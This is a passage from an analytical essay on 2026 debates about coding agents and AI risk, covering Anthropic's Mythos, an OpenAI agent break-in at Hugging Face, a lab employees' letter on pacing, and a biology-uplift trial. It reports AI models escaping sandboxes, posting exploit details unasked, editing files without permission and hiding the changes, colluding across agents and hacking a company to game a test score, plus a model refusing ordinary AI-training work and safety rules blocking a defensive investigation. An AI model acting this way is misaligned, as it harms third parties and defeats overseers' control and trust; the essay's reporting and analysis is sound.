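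One commenter thought Hashimoto meant companies that had handed their thinking and decisions to AI, not people who used it to write code. Hashimoto agreed and said he used AI a ton and was having more fun than ever. Others objected to the word "psychosis", saying that it is a serious illness and that believing too much in a tool is a difference of opinion about engineering.

Many commenters described what was happening in workplaces. One user said a friend had about a year's experience managing networks and none in programming when the friend's employer gave the whole organization coding agents and told everyone to automate everything. Another said a friend had been ordered to use AI for fear that competitors would. A third user, who helped customers connect their software to a company's system, kept getting requests for help with programs that used invented field names, such as "width" and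 "height", and had probably been written with an AI's help.

Someone at a large technology company felt he must be in a different profession. He hadn't written a line of code since about February. His team was releasing more features without more failures and fixing old problems it had never had time for, though reviewing the changes was becoming a bottleneck. The team's services all used the same technology, the team reviewed every change, and he planned the work before giving it to an agent. Hashimoto's complaint and this report can both be true, because a tool that helps a disciplined team can also help a careless one create problems faster.

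Maintenance may decide which effect is larger. Willison quoted the software consultant James Shore, who had worked out the problem that month:

maintenance cost = amount of code × cost of maintaining each piece

If a team doubles its output and each piece takes as much work to maintain as before, its maintenance work doubles. If each piece also takes twice as much work because nobody understands it, the total quadruples. The total stays the same only if each piece takes half as much work. Agents can do maintenance too, and the man at the large company thought his were doing it well, but a team that adopted them in 2026 would not know for years how much maintenance its code needed.

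Willison had some sympathy with the diagnosis. In his May talk he said he had a short bout of "LLM psychosis" over the winter holidays, when he started wildly ambitious projects to see what the agents could do. One was a version of JavaScript written in Python, which was slow, buggy and insecure, and which nobody needed. He has since quietly retired several other projects from those weeks.

### Use, trust and worry

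Famous programmers and angry commenters are a poor sample of the profession. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey, and its results for 2024 and 2025 include these:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| View AI tools favorably | 72% | 60% |
| Distrust the accuracy of AI tools | 31% | 46% |
| Do not see AI as a threat to their job | 68% | 64% |

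Use and distrust both rose, while worry about jobs hardly changed. People who use a tool every day see more of its mistakes, and some of the new users may have been reluctant but required to use it by their employers. The respondents answered in mid-2025, before the models that impressed Sanfilippo existed.

Sonar, which sells code-checking software, published a smaller survey of more than 1,100 developers in January 2026. It found that 96 percent did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. The 96 percent is less striking than it sounds, since sensible programmers don't fully trust anyone's code, and Sonar profits from the worry. It is more interesting that about half the developers sometimes added this code without checking it.

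It can be reasonable to rely on something you distrust. One Hacker News commenter, whom Willison quoted in August 2025, pointed out that most branches of engineering have always dealt with unreliable components. Factory designers, for example, plan for operators' mistakes. Software engineers had been unusual in expecting their components to do the same thing every time.

### Usefulness, jobs and pace

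Engineers changed their minds most about whether coding agents were useful. The data scientist Max Woolf, who called himself a skeptic, tried to find tasks the new models couldn't do by giving them work that would have taken him months, but they kept completing it. He complained that he could not say in public how much better they were than models only a few months older without sounding like a promoter. By November 2026, Willison had mentioned on Hacker News that he rarely looked at the code of his small 3D projects.

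Not all engineers changed their minds. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the Hacker News thread on Willison's talk, one user was still struggling to get the latest models to build a game and wondered how much of the "inflection point" was marketing. Public changes of mind also make the shift in opinion look larger than it was, because people who try a new model and keep their old opinion seldom write an essay about it.

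Opinions about jobs are harder to interpret. In 2024, most of the programmers Pan and colleagues interviewed did not fear for their jobs. In 2026, Sanfilippo was worried about layoffs, and Willison thought mid-career engineers were in more danger than beginners. A commenter in the thread on Hashimoto's remark expected to be fired soon for disagreeing with his employer about AI, and hated the AI companies for what they had done to his career. Another had found ChatGPT a godsend for database work, but thought nobody cared about such gains, "Just the ones that will completely replace us."

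Agents could reduce the number of programmers without fully replacing any of them. Sanfilippo asked whether companies would use them to build more or to employ fewer people, and simple arithmetic shows why he couldn't answer:

engineers needed = demand for software ÷ output per engineer

An engineer can be convinced that agents work and still not know whether to worry about his job, because that also depends on how much demand grows. If output per engineer rises by 50% and demand by 20%, companies need 20% fewer engineers (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8). If demand rises by 80% instead, they need 20% more (1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2).

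Changes in views about the pace of progress are easier to document, because some people had stated their expectations beforehand. Sanfilippo had expected this progress to take a few more years. Sumner, who knew both Bun and the model well, told Hacker News that he would very probably discard the port, but he merged it within days. Thomas Ptacek, whose 2025 essay had attacked skeptics of AI coding tools, wrote in the thread on Willison's talk that people in computer security had seen another big turning point in spring 2026. That November, Willison published a post titled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months".

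Some of the apparent suddenness may come from when people tried the models. Willison described the improvement as incremental, but he and many others first tested the agents seriously over the same winter holiday. A steady improvement feels like a jump when a tool starts to save more work than it creates, especially when thousands of people notice within the same two weeks. In another Hacker News thread, a user who valued AI highly thought that major pieces were still needed before a system could direct itself better than an expert. He was open to seeing such a system within five years but doubted that it would come so quickly.

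### Extinction

There is little evidence that coding agents changed anyone's mind about extinction. Sanfilippo, Willison and Sumner don't discuss extinction in the posts where they describe how agents changed their work, but those posts are about programming, so their opinions can't be inferred from the omission. Showing a change would require the same person's views from before and after, which a single comment doesn't provide.

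Some comments do show how experience with agents can lead to worry. In the thread where the user described the missing pieces, another user wrote that AI was getting strong enough for things to go badly if people gave it general directions and access to live systems. A third expected rare mistakes to do more damage as models improved and people trusted them with more. A fourth connected this to alignment, writing that companies train every AI on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and that what they want is itself a stand-in for what would be good for society. These comments are mostly about accidents, and none of the commenters said they had once been unworried. One participant had already argued in a 2022 paper that society was bound to create an antisocial AGI, so his worry predates the agents of 2026.

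Other users drew the opposite conclusion from supervising agents every day. One called AI "just software", inert until a person uses it with some intention. He said that Claude Code was great but that, in his experience, it would wipe out a database even after someone had told it not to. He offered this as proof that the software needs a person. An agent that makes such mistakes would be bad at conspiring, but its user also failed to control it, which critics could cite as proof that a person's instructions are not enough.

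The user who saw missing pieces called AI an "exoskeleton" for an expert and a "stooge" when it worked alone. But he wrote that if anyone built an AI that could direct itself and make better choices than a human expert, people had better have their debts paid and their bunkers stocked. His confidence applied to the agents he was using, and he would lose it if agents became much better.

Several commenters relied on the fact that an agent starts only when a person tells it to. In Sumner's port, agents started this way still ruined one another's work, which nobody had asked them to do. Sumner started the loops, and dozens of agents then worked in parallel for days. About two minutes into the full run, one agent used a command that set aside unfinished work in the shared folder, another brought it back, and then an agent ran a command that discards changes. Sumner noticed, banned the commands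 and restarted the job. Supervision worked because the damage was visible, he was watching, and the agents did nothing to hide it. The argument for extinction risk concerns systems for which at least one of those conditions fails.

Willison's precautions fit this experience. In September 2026 he told Hacker News users that he wanted control over which outside services an agent could reach, a way to keep passwords from it, and good records of what it did. An engineer can want all of that without believing in AI extinction risk, because the same precautions make sense for any unreliable program with access to a company's systems.

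The suspicion of motives from 2023 also survived. A commenter in the same thread wrote, "The Apocalypse sells", and thought AI companies were afraid that people would discover AI was just another useful tool. That charge never depended on the tools being bad. Agents that work well undermine the argument that a model can't threaten the world if it fails at routine programming. They do much less to undermine the belief that warnings are advertising, or that a language model is only an instrument of the person using it.

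A rough calculation shows how an engineer could change his mind about a great deal and be no more worried than before. Suppose his estimate of the risk is the chance that AI becomes capable enough to take over, multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone if it did become that capable:

| | Capable enough | Lethal if capable | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using agents | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
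| Impressed by their ability | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Impressed, and reassured by supervising them | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

The engineer in the middle row now puts the risk five times higher than he did before. The engineer in the last row has changed both of his beliefs, but his estimate is the same as it was originally. How much that should reassure him depends on how good his reasons are for thinking that a far more capable system would be as easy to correct as the agents he uses now.

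## Dangerous models, escaped agents and calls to slow down in 2026

In spring 2026 Hacker News users began arguing about models that their makers called dangerous. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, because it was so good at finding security holes in software that the industry needed time to prepare. Instead, a small group of organizations would use it to find and repair holes through Project Glasswing. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had already found thousands of serious holes, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasons in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

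Many commenters doubted that Anthropic was withholding Mythos because it was dangerous. In *System Card*, a Hacker News thread with 839 points about Anthropic's 244-page report on the model, one user thought Mythos was too large and expensive to offer at a price people would pay. Another assumed that Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet demand. Others pointed out that the company was preparing to go public and would benefit from a reputation for frightening technology. In later threads, users recalled that in 2019, when Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company had held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, as too dangerous. OpenAI released it in full nine months later, and no disaster followed.

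The report's account of the model's behavior in tests alarmed other users. Anthropic had told an early version to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, and to notify a researcher if it succeeded. It escaped, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. In another test, the model edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history.

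A skeptical user thought the sandwich was there for drama, and asked what kind of sandbox lets a model read the program that guards it. The same user saw a contradiction in the report, which described Mythos as Anthropic's best-aligned model and also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. But a model can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. Suppose an old model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and causes $1,000 of damage each time, while a new one does so in one task out of 10,000 but causes $100,000 of damage:

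old model: $1,000 ÷ 1,000 = $1 per task

new model: $100,000 ÷ 10,000 = $10 per task

### Marketing and the British tests

The suspicion of marketing was reasonable while Anthropic was the only judge of its own model. One commenter warned that test results can be gamed and that outsiders could not reproduce Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon published its own results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

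The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. Its tests are good evidence against the claim that Mythos was an ordinary model that got a lot of publicity. They don't show whether Anthropic was also short of computing power or glad of the attention, and both could be true even if Mythos was unusually capable.

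Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, but that some doubted the most alarming claims. Hacker News users had doubts too. One pointed out that cheaper AI tools had found dozens of security holes in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos had found only one, which was minor. But if the cheaper tools searched first, they would have left fewer holes for Mythos to find.

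In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) accepted that Anthropic's model was powerful but argued that a company should not decide alone what to do with a technology that can find thousands of flaws in systems everyone depends on. Several Hacker News users were also angry about who had access. One wrote that the tone of the AI race had changed for them because the public would now get only second-best models. That complaint makes sense only if the best models are valuable, while other critics of Anthropic thought Mythos was a stunt.

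### Fable 5 and the June essay

By June, Anthropic's customers were complaining about what a newer model, Claude Fable 5, refused to do. One user said it would not help write ordinary software for training other models. Restrictions like this are easy to distrust because they protect the model's maker from competition as well as the public from misuse.

On 10 June, Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation that contrasted fast-moving AI with slow-moving politics. It accompanied Anthropic's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous models. In the first hour of the Hacker News thread, many commenters accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Some thought that the talk of Mythos as too dangerous and the restrictions on Fable had been preparation for this lobbying.

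One commenter was baffled by these replies. He granted that the head of a company about to sell shares has reasons to exaggerate, but thought it absurd to ignore everything Amodei said for that reason when models had gone from barely writing a sentence to resembling junior developers in a few years. Someone replied that people had gone from the Wright brothers' first flight to the moon within a lifetime and expected jet packs next, but that sixty years later airlines were still flying versions of the Boeing 737.

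The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a trend will continue. But to predict in 1969 that flight was about to stall, people would have needed to know about fuel, cost and the lack of anything profitable to do on the moon, not just the speed of past progress. Similarly, a skeptic who expects AI to stall needs to name the obstacle. Another user suggested a simpler test of sincerity, saying he agreed that AI threatened society and so did not build it.

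### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the test. The AI agents got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for a way to do well on the test.

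On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions, and OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. OpenAI brought in outside security advisers and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

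METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had thought they were isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had initially suggested that they were trying to steal the answers.

The thread mfiguiere (2026) started on the day of OpenAI's admission drew a wide range of reactions. One user was charmed that the model had cheated on its exam by passing a harder one, and called it a good bot. Another replied that it would eventually kill everyone because somebody had asked it to make the world peaceful. A third suspected OpenAI of exaggerating, since the test's data was available elsewhere without hacking.

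A commenter in a later thread went further and thought OpenAI had everything to gain by staging the incident. But Hugging Face reported the break-in first, when it didn't know who was behind it. A staged attack would have required OpenAI to commit a serious offense against another company, or Hugging Face to take part in the deception.

Users disagreed about what had failed. One said OpenAI had let its testing get out of control. Another replied that the company had taken precautions and that people should discuss how the containment failed and how to improve it. A third thought the root cause was that OpenAI's next model was better at attack than its staff and current models were at defense, and that this problem would get worse with every new model.

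Thomas Ptacek, who works in computer security and programming, blamed poor practice. In a remark that Willison quoted, he said that an open model from 2025 could escape from a sandbox and break into most networks if given the right tools, and that the incident surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. If he is right, the break-in doesn't show a sudden leap in ability, and anyone who downloaded such a model already has access to that ability.

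Willison found it easier to understand how OpenAI had missed the agents' behavior once he learned that it happened while the company was training a new model. Training by reward runs thousands of tasks at once, so a tiny fraction of agents leaving messages for one another could go unnoticed. He also suspected that developers don't train a model to hold back until later in the process.

The break-in involved both poor security practice and a loss of control. A better sandbox might have stopped these agents, but a company has lost control of its software when that software attacks strangers for days without the company's knowledge. The break-in was also a real case of software doing harm without wanting anything. Training had rewarded the agents for high scores, and they broke into a company to get one, much as the boat-racing program drove in circles for points.

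The agents' behavior was still a long way from what the argument for extinction requires. They pursued a score, not money or power, and people stopped them once they knew what was happening. In the July thread, one user argued that a superintelligent model could never spread by itself because it would be too big to move. Another replied that a couple of terabytes is not much. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, 2 terabytes would take:

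(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds

That is under four and a half hours. A stolen copy would also need expensive chips to run, and somebody might notice their use. A model's large size makes escape slower and easier to notice, but not impossible.

Supporters of open models drew a different lesson. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safety rules blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Users later cited this case of safeguards hindering defense in arguments about regulation.

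### The letter from inside the labs

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,100 people signed it on the first day, and 1,324 had signed by early August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023 and now ran his own company. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

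The signatories worried that AI was starting to do the research that produces better AI, and that competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they thought the world "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Unlike the Future of Life Institute in 2023, they did not call for an immediate pause.

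Four days earlier, a group of companies had published a letter defending open models. Its 235 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News. Anthropic did not sign it, but said it had never advocated banning open models. Many people on Hacker News read the employees' letter as a response to the companies' letter.

The thread's first commenter had friends at AI labs who took the risks seriously, and was discouraged that other users were making shallow remarks about self-interest instead of discussing what an agreement might contain. The hundreds of replies included most of the arguments that had circulated on the site for a decade.

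### Earlier panics

One user wrote that people had predicted disaster from every technology in history, and that the disaster never came. Others gave the examples of the printing press, novels, cars, television, video games, cryptography and the Beatles.

The first reply was that novelists and game designers had not made those predictions, whereas many of the people warning about AI were building it. Charles Dickens, for example, didn't think novels rotted the brain. The skeptic offered a counterexample in *Don Quixote*, a great novel about a man who loses his mind from reading. Someone pointed out that Cervantes was mocking the chivalric romances his hero read, not the kind of book he was writing.

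The makers of nuclear weapons are a better example. Several of them feared their invention could destroy civilization, and few people now think they were foolish. The list of panics also leaves out warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so it makes warnings look less reliable than they are.

A second reply was that nobody could ever point to a past technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to do it. The effect can be worked out for an imaginary case. Suppose many civilizations each develop ten technologies, and each technology carries a 5 percent chance of extinction. The share that survives all ten is:

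0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If four civilizations in ten die out, historians in each of the other six can truthfully report that every prediction of extinction was wrong. They would have the same record if the technologies had been perfectly safe. The chance of survival would then have been 100 percent rather than 60 percent, so a clean record is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than the skeptic supposed.

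People survive smaller disasters, so these can be counted. If AI were heading toward catastrophe, we might expect increasingly large accidents along the way. The break-in at Hugging Face could be an early one, though a single incident doesn't establish a trend. However, a quick takeover by a system that hid its intentions might come without much warning.

Some users reduced the same argument to a slogan, "nothing ever happens". One called it the strongest predictive model anyone could have. Another replied with the example of the economist Bryan Caplan, who often bet against dramatic change and almost always won. In 2023 he bet that AI would not soon get top marks in his economics exams. Within months, a new model got an A, and he wrote that base rates had failed him. The user added that steady improvement was now normal in AI, so a sudden halt would be the surprise.

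Caplan's exam tested AI capability. A person can learn from it to stop betting against AI progress and still reasonably bet against extinction. The slogan's weakness is that it implies the same answer to every question, so it can't be used to distinguish between these two bets.

The skeptics' argument was stronger when it cited particular forecasts. In another 2026 thread, a user complained that for three years experts had said every six months that programmers would lose their jobs within six months. Those predictions had dates and failed, so the people who made them deserve less trust, including about extinction. But one quiet decade, or even several, would not refute an estimate of a 5 percent chance of disaster per decade.

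### The burden of proof

The user who listed the panics also said that those who warn of a risk bear the burden of proof, and should describe one specific to AI before asking for special laws. Another user thought people should first confirm that AGI was coming, especially when companies worth trillions of dollars depended on everyone believing it. Someone replied by asking what would happen if a system well short of AGI was dangerous in ways nobody could easily handle, a fair question given that month's events.

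The rule about the burden of proof works well for beliefs. Nobody should believe that AI will kill everyone until they have seen a good argument. It works less well for precautions, because people regularly protect themselves against things that will probably not happen. A homeowner doesn't need proof of a fire before buying a smoke alarm. A precaution is worth taking if:

chance it is needed × harm it would prevent > cost of the precaution

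Developing the ability to pause would cost far less than pausing. Suppose a long pause would cost the world $2 trillion in lost growth, and preparing for one would cost $10 billion. If a pause could prevent $50 trillion in harm, it makes sense only if the chance of needing it is above 4 percent, while preparing for it makes sense above 0.02 percent, as long as the preparations would work. The signatories asked for the preparations, so critics who demanded proof of danger were often answering a stronger proposal than the one in the letter.

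Critics had two good responses. First, they argued that caution also harms people. One user blamed fear of nuclear power for decades of burning coal and oil, and a European described industries ruined by excessive caution. A third user said he heard every day from teenagers in poor countries who were learning engineering from an AI model, and that restrictions would shut them out. Second, they disputed the $10 billion cost of building the means to pause. One user thought those means would amount to a worldwide surveillance state, which would do enormous harm even if no one ever used it for a pause.

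Both responses accept that the question depends on how bad the possible outcomes are and how likely they are. They are better arguments than the demand for proof because they could persuade someone who thinks the danger is real. The probabilities were still guesses. A user in another thread found it ridiculous to compare the risk of AI with that of a nuclear plant, because nobody could say how to measure the risk of AI. He was right about the measurement, but that is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

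### What the employees stood to gain

Since 2023, commenters had accused chief executives of seeking regulatory capture. Now they accused more than a thousand employees of it too. One wrote that these employees could make life-changing money if their companies sold shares to the public before cheap open models destroyed the profits. He added that the nuclear scientists at Los Alamos had no prospect of such fortunes.

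Defenders noted that some signatories came from small firms with little influence over regulators, and that employees of rival companies had signed together. Skeptics found the first point interesting but inconclusive, since staff often move between companies and the companies invest in one another. Slower frontier AI development could also reduce the value of the labs' shares, because investors were paying for rapid growth. The shares would rise only if the rules hurt the labs' competitors more than the labs themselves.

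Even if they did, the motive for any one person to sign would be tiny. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million in shares, favorable rules would raise their value by 30 percent, and the whole letter makes such rules 1 percentage point more likely. The letter is then worth $9,000 to her. Her own signature is one of 1,324:

$9,000 ÷ 1,324 ≈ $7

Seven dollars would persuade few people to tell the world that their work might be catastrophic, so calculated greed is a poor explanation of the letter. One commenter proposed a better one, self-deception. He thought the signatories might sincerely believe they were acting for the right reasons, but that large sums of money make people very good at justifying themselves. This could well be true of some signatories, and equally of engineers whose own businesses depend on cheap open models.

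Some users found the letter's timing suspicious because share sales were approaching and Chinese models were catching up. The letter appeared one week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi wrote that many people had grown far more alarmed as details of the incident emerged.

One user also objected to the conduct of OpenAI's employees, who had threatened to leave in 2023 unless the board brought Altman back. He argued that they had chosen growth when they could have slowed down, and wanted everyone else to slow down now that they were on top. Someone replied that many signatories worked at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded because they didn't trust Altman, so those signatories at least were consistent.

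Many commenters said that anyone who believed the letter should resign. Others usually replied that the company would hire someone less worried, and that governments saved the ozone layer by banning the chemicals, not workers by quitting their jobs at chemical plants. One user added that some people had resigned, including Geoffrey Hinton, and others had refused to join the labs. The letter came from people who had accepted the jobs and stayed, which made their alarm more striking.

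That is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but the signatories had more power than a single worker at a chemical plant. They included Amodei, who could have delayed his company's next model. More than a thousand researchers could also have gone on strike, as one commenter suggested. The critics were entitled to ask why a group with so much influence over AI development was asking the government to restrain it.

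Both sides questioned each other's motives. A supporter of the letter said engineers dismissed AI progress because it threatened the skill that gave them their status. Someone rightly called this an ad hominem attack. Like the argument about shares, it doesn't show that the other side is wrong, since an engineer who fears for her job may still be right.

### Whether a slowdown could hold

Users who accepted that AI was dangerous often still opposed slowing down. One, who expected AI to become extremely powerful, argued that some country would always break an agreement to slow down, because doing so secretly might give it a permanent advantage. He thought the US would slow down while its rivals did not, leaving a less careful country in the lead.

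His argument depends on how likely a cheat is to be caught. If cheating brings a gain G when it succeeds and a penalty P when inspectors detect it, and they detect it with probability d, a country that cares only about its own advantage will cheat if:

(1 − d) × G > d × P

If the gain from cheating is twice the penalty, inspectors need to catch more than two thirds of cheats to make cheating unprofitable, and more than 95 percent if the gain is 20 times the penalty. The more decisive people think advanced AI will be, the harder it is to design an agreement they can trust. The same belief makes an uncontrolled race more frightening, which is why the two sides could agree on how powerful AI will be and reach opposite conclusions.

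Several users discussed whether inspections could work. Nuclear tests can be detected because they shake the ground, but a data center looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Others replied that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could track where they go. Tracking may become harder as more countries learn to make these chips.

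Both sides could find examples in history. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some early genetic engineering experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Most countries promised not to develop biological weapons, though some broke that promise. After the world banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Chinese factories began releasing one of them again around 2012. Scientists noticed only in 2018, and the emissions had largely stopped by 2020. People can read this as proof that agreements fail or that monitoring eventually catches violations, though six years would be a long time for a secret AI project to go unnoticed.

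One user thought no agreement was necessary, because a model trained on human writing absorbs human values. The user argued that if companies gave everyone the original models, before any further training, millions of copies would work toward different ends and balance one another, as people do. A critic replied that human intelligence had been very bad for the species that people drove extinct. Resembling humans is a weak guarantee of good behavior, since a model trained on human writing can imitate a criminal as easily as a saint. But the proposal responds to a serious concern that a few companies may choose a powerful machine's values for everyone, and choose badly.

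### Whether an AI could help someone make a plague

Signatories and their defenders often mentioned biological weapons. Many commenters found this the least believable danger, and one of them had studied how governments tested such fears. In the 1960s, an American laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb, and they succeeded in less than three years. He wrote that this showed knowledge was not the main obstacle, which was why governments concentrated on controlling materials.

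He thought that programmers misjudge biology because they have spent their lives with computers. Failed code does no harm and can be tried again a minute later, but a mistake with a deadly virus can kill the person who makes it. He listed trained researchers who had died this way. He also described Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had scientists, laboratories and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons appear to have killed nobody.

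A critic answered that he was discussing amateurs, when the greater danger was an expert who could use AI to do work that had previously needed a team. The risk of accidents also reduces the chance of success without removing it. If N people try something, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If AI raises each person's chance to 3 percent, that figure rises to about 26 percent. The public is then in much more danger, even though almost everyone still fails.

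Another skeptic said he would change his mind if scientists without shares in AI companies showed that someone with a year of high-school chemistry and a chatbot could build a weapon far deadlier than a gun. Nobody could ethically run that experiment, but researchers can give beginners harmless tasks that need similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and language models, and half could use only the internet. The main results were:

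| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row is four people out of 77 versus five out of 76. The skeptics were right that laboratory work is difficult and that a chatbot does not turn a beginner into a virologist. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the sequence, with or without AI.

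The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI was a hindrance) to 2.62.

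The participants were also beginners, so the trial provides no evidence about an expert working alone, which was the critic's worry. The models dated from mid-2025, before the improvements that changed many programmers' minds, and no one had published a similar trial with the models of 2026. In the thread on Mythos, a user noticed that the new model had only about matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than five months older, in a virology test. Models may be improving more slowly in biology than in programming, but a single test by the company that makes the model can't establish that.

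Several users concluded that governments should watch laboratories and the firms that make DNA to order, rather than restrict AI. Screening DNA orders would be useful even if AI gave attackers no help, since it would also stop people who learned from textbooks. It would not prevent attacks on computers, where an attacker loses almost nothing by failing. By the commenter's own reasoning about code and laboratories, engineers should worry about hacking first.

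### September

On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it had classed as reaching the "Critical" level of risk for cyberattacks. kibae's thread *GPT-6 Astra* had nearly 600 points after an hour. An early commenter thought a chart of test scores was misleading because OpenAI's new model had used better supporting software than the other models shown. People can take either side of such a dispute about a model's capability, whatever they think about its safety.

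Later that month, the companies did some of what commenters had told them to do. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

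In July, critics had said that if the labs believed their own warnings, they should stop releasing models before any law required it. OpenAI was now giving up a product it could have sold, which made its warning more credible. Its competitors remained free to sell theirs, so the warning was also harder to explain as an attempt to restrain them. But OpenAI had accidentally attacked another company that summer, and it could have made the same decision because it feared lawsuits and further embarrassment, without believing that AI might cause extinction.
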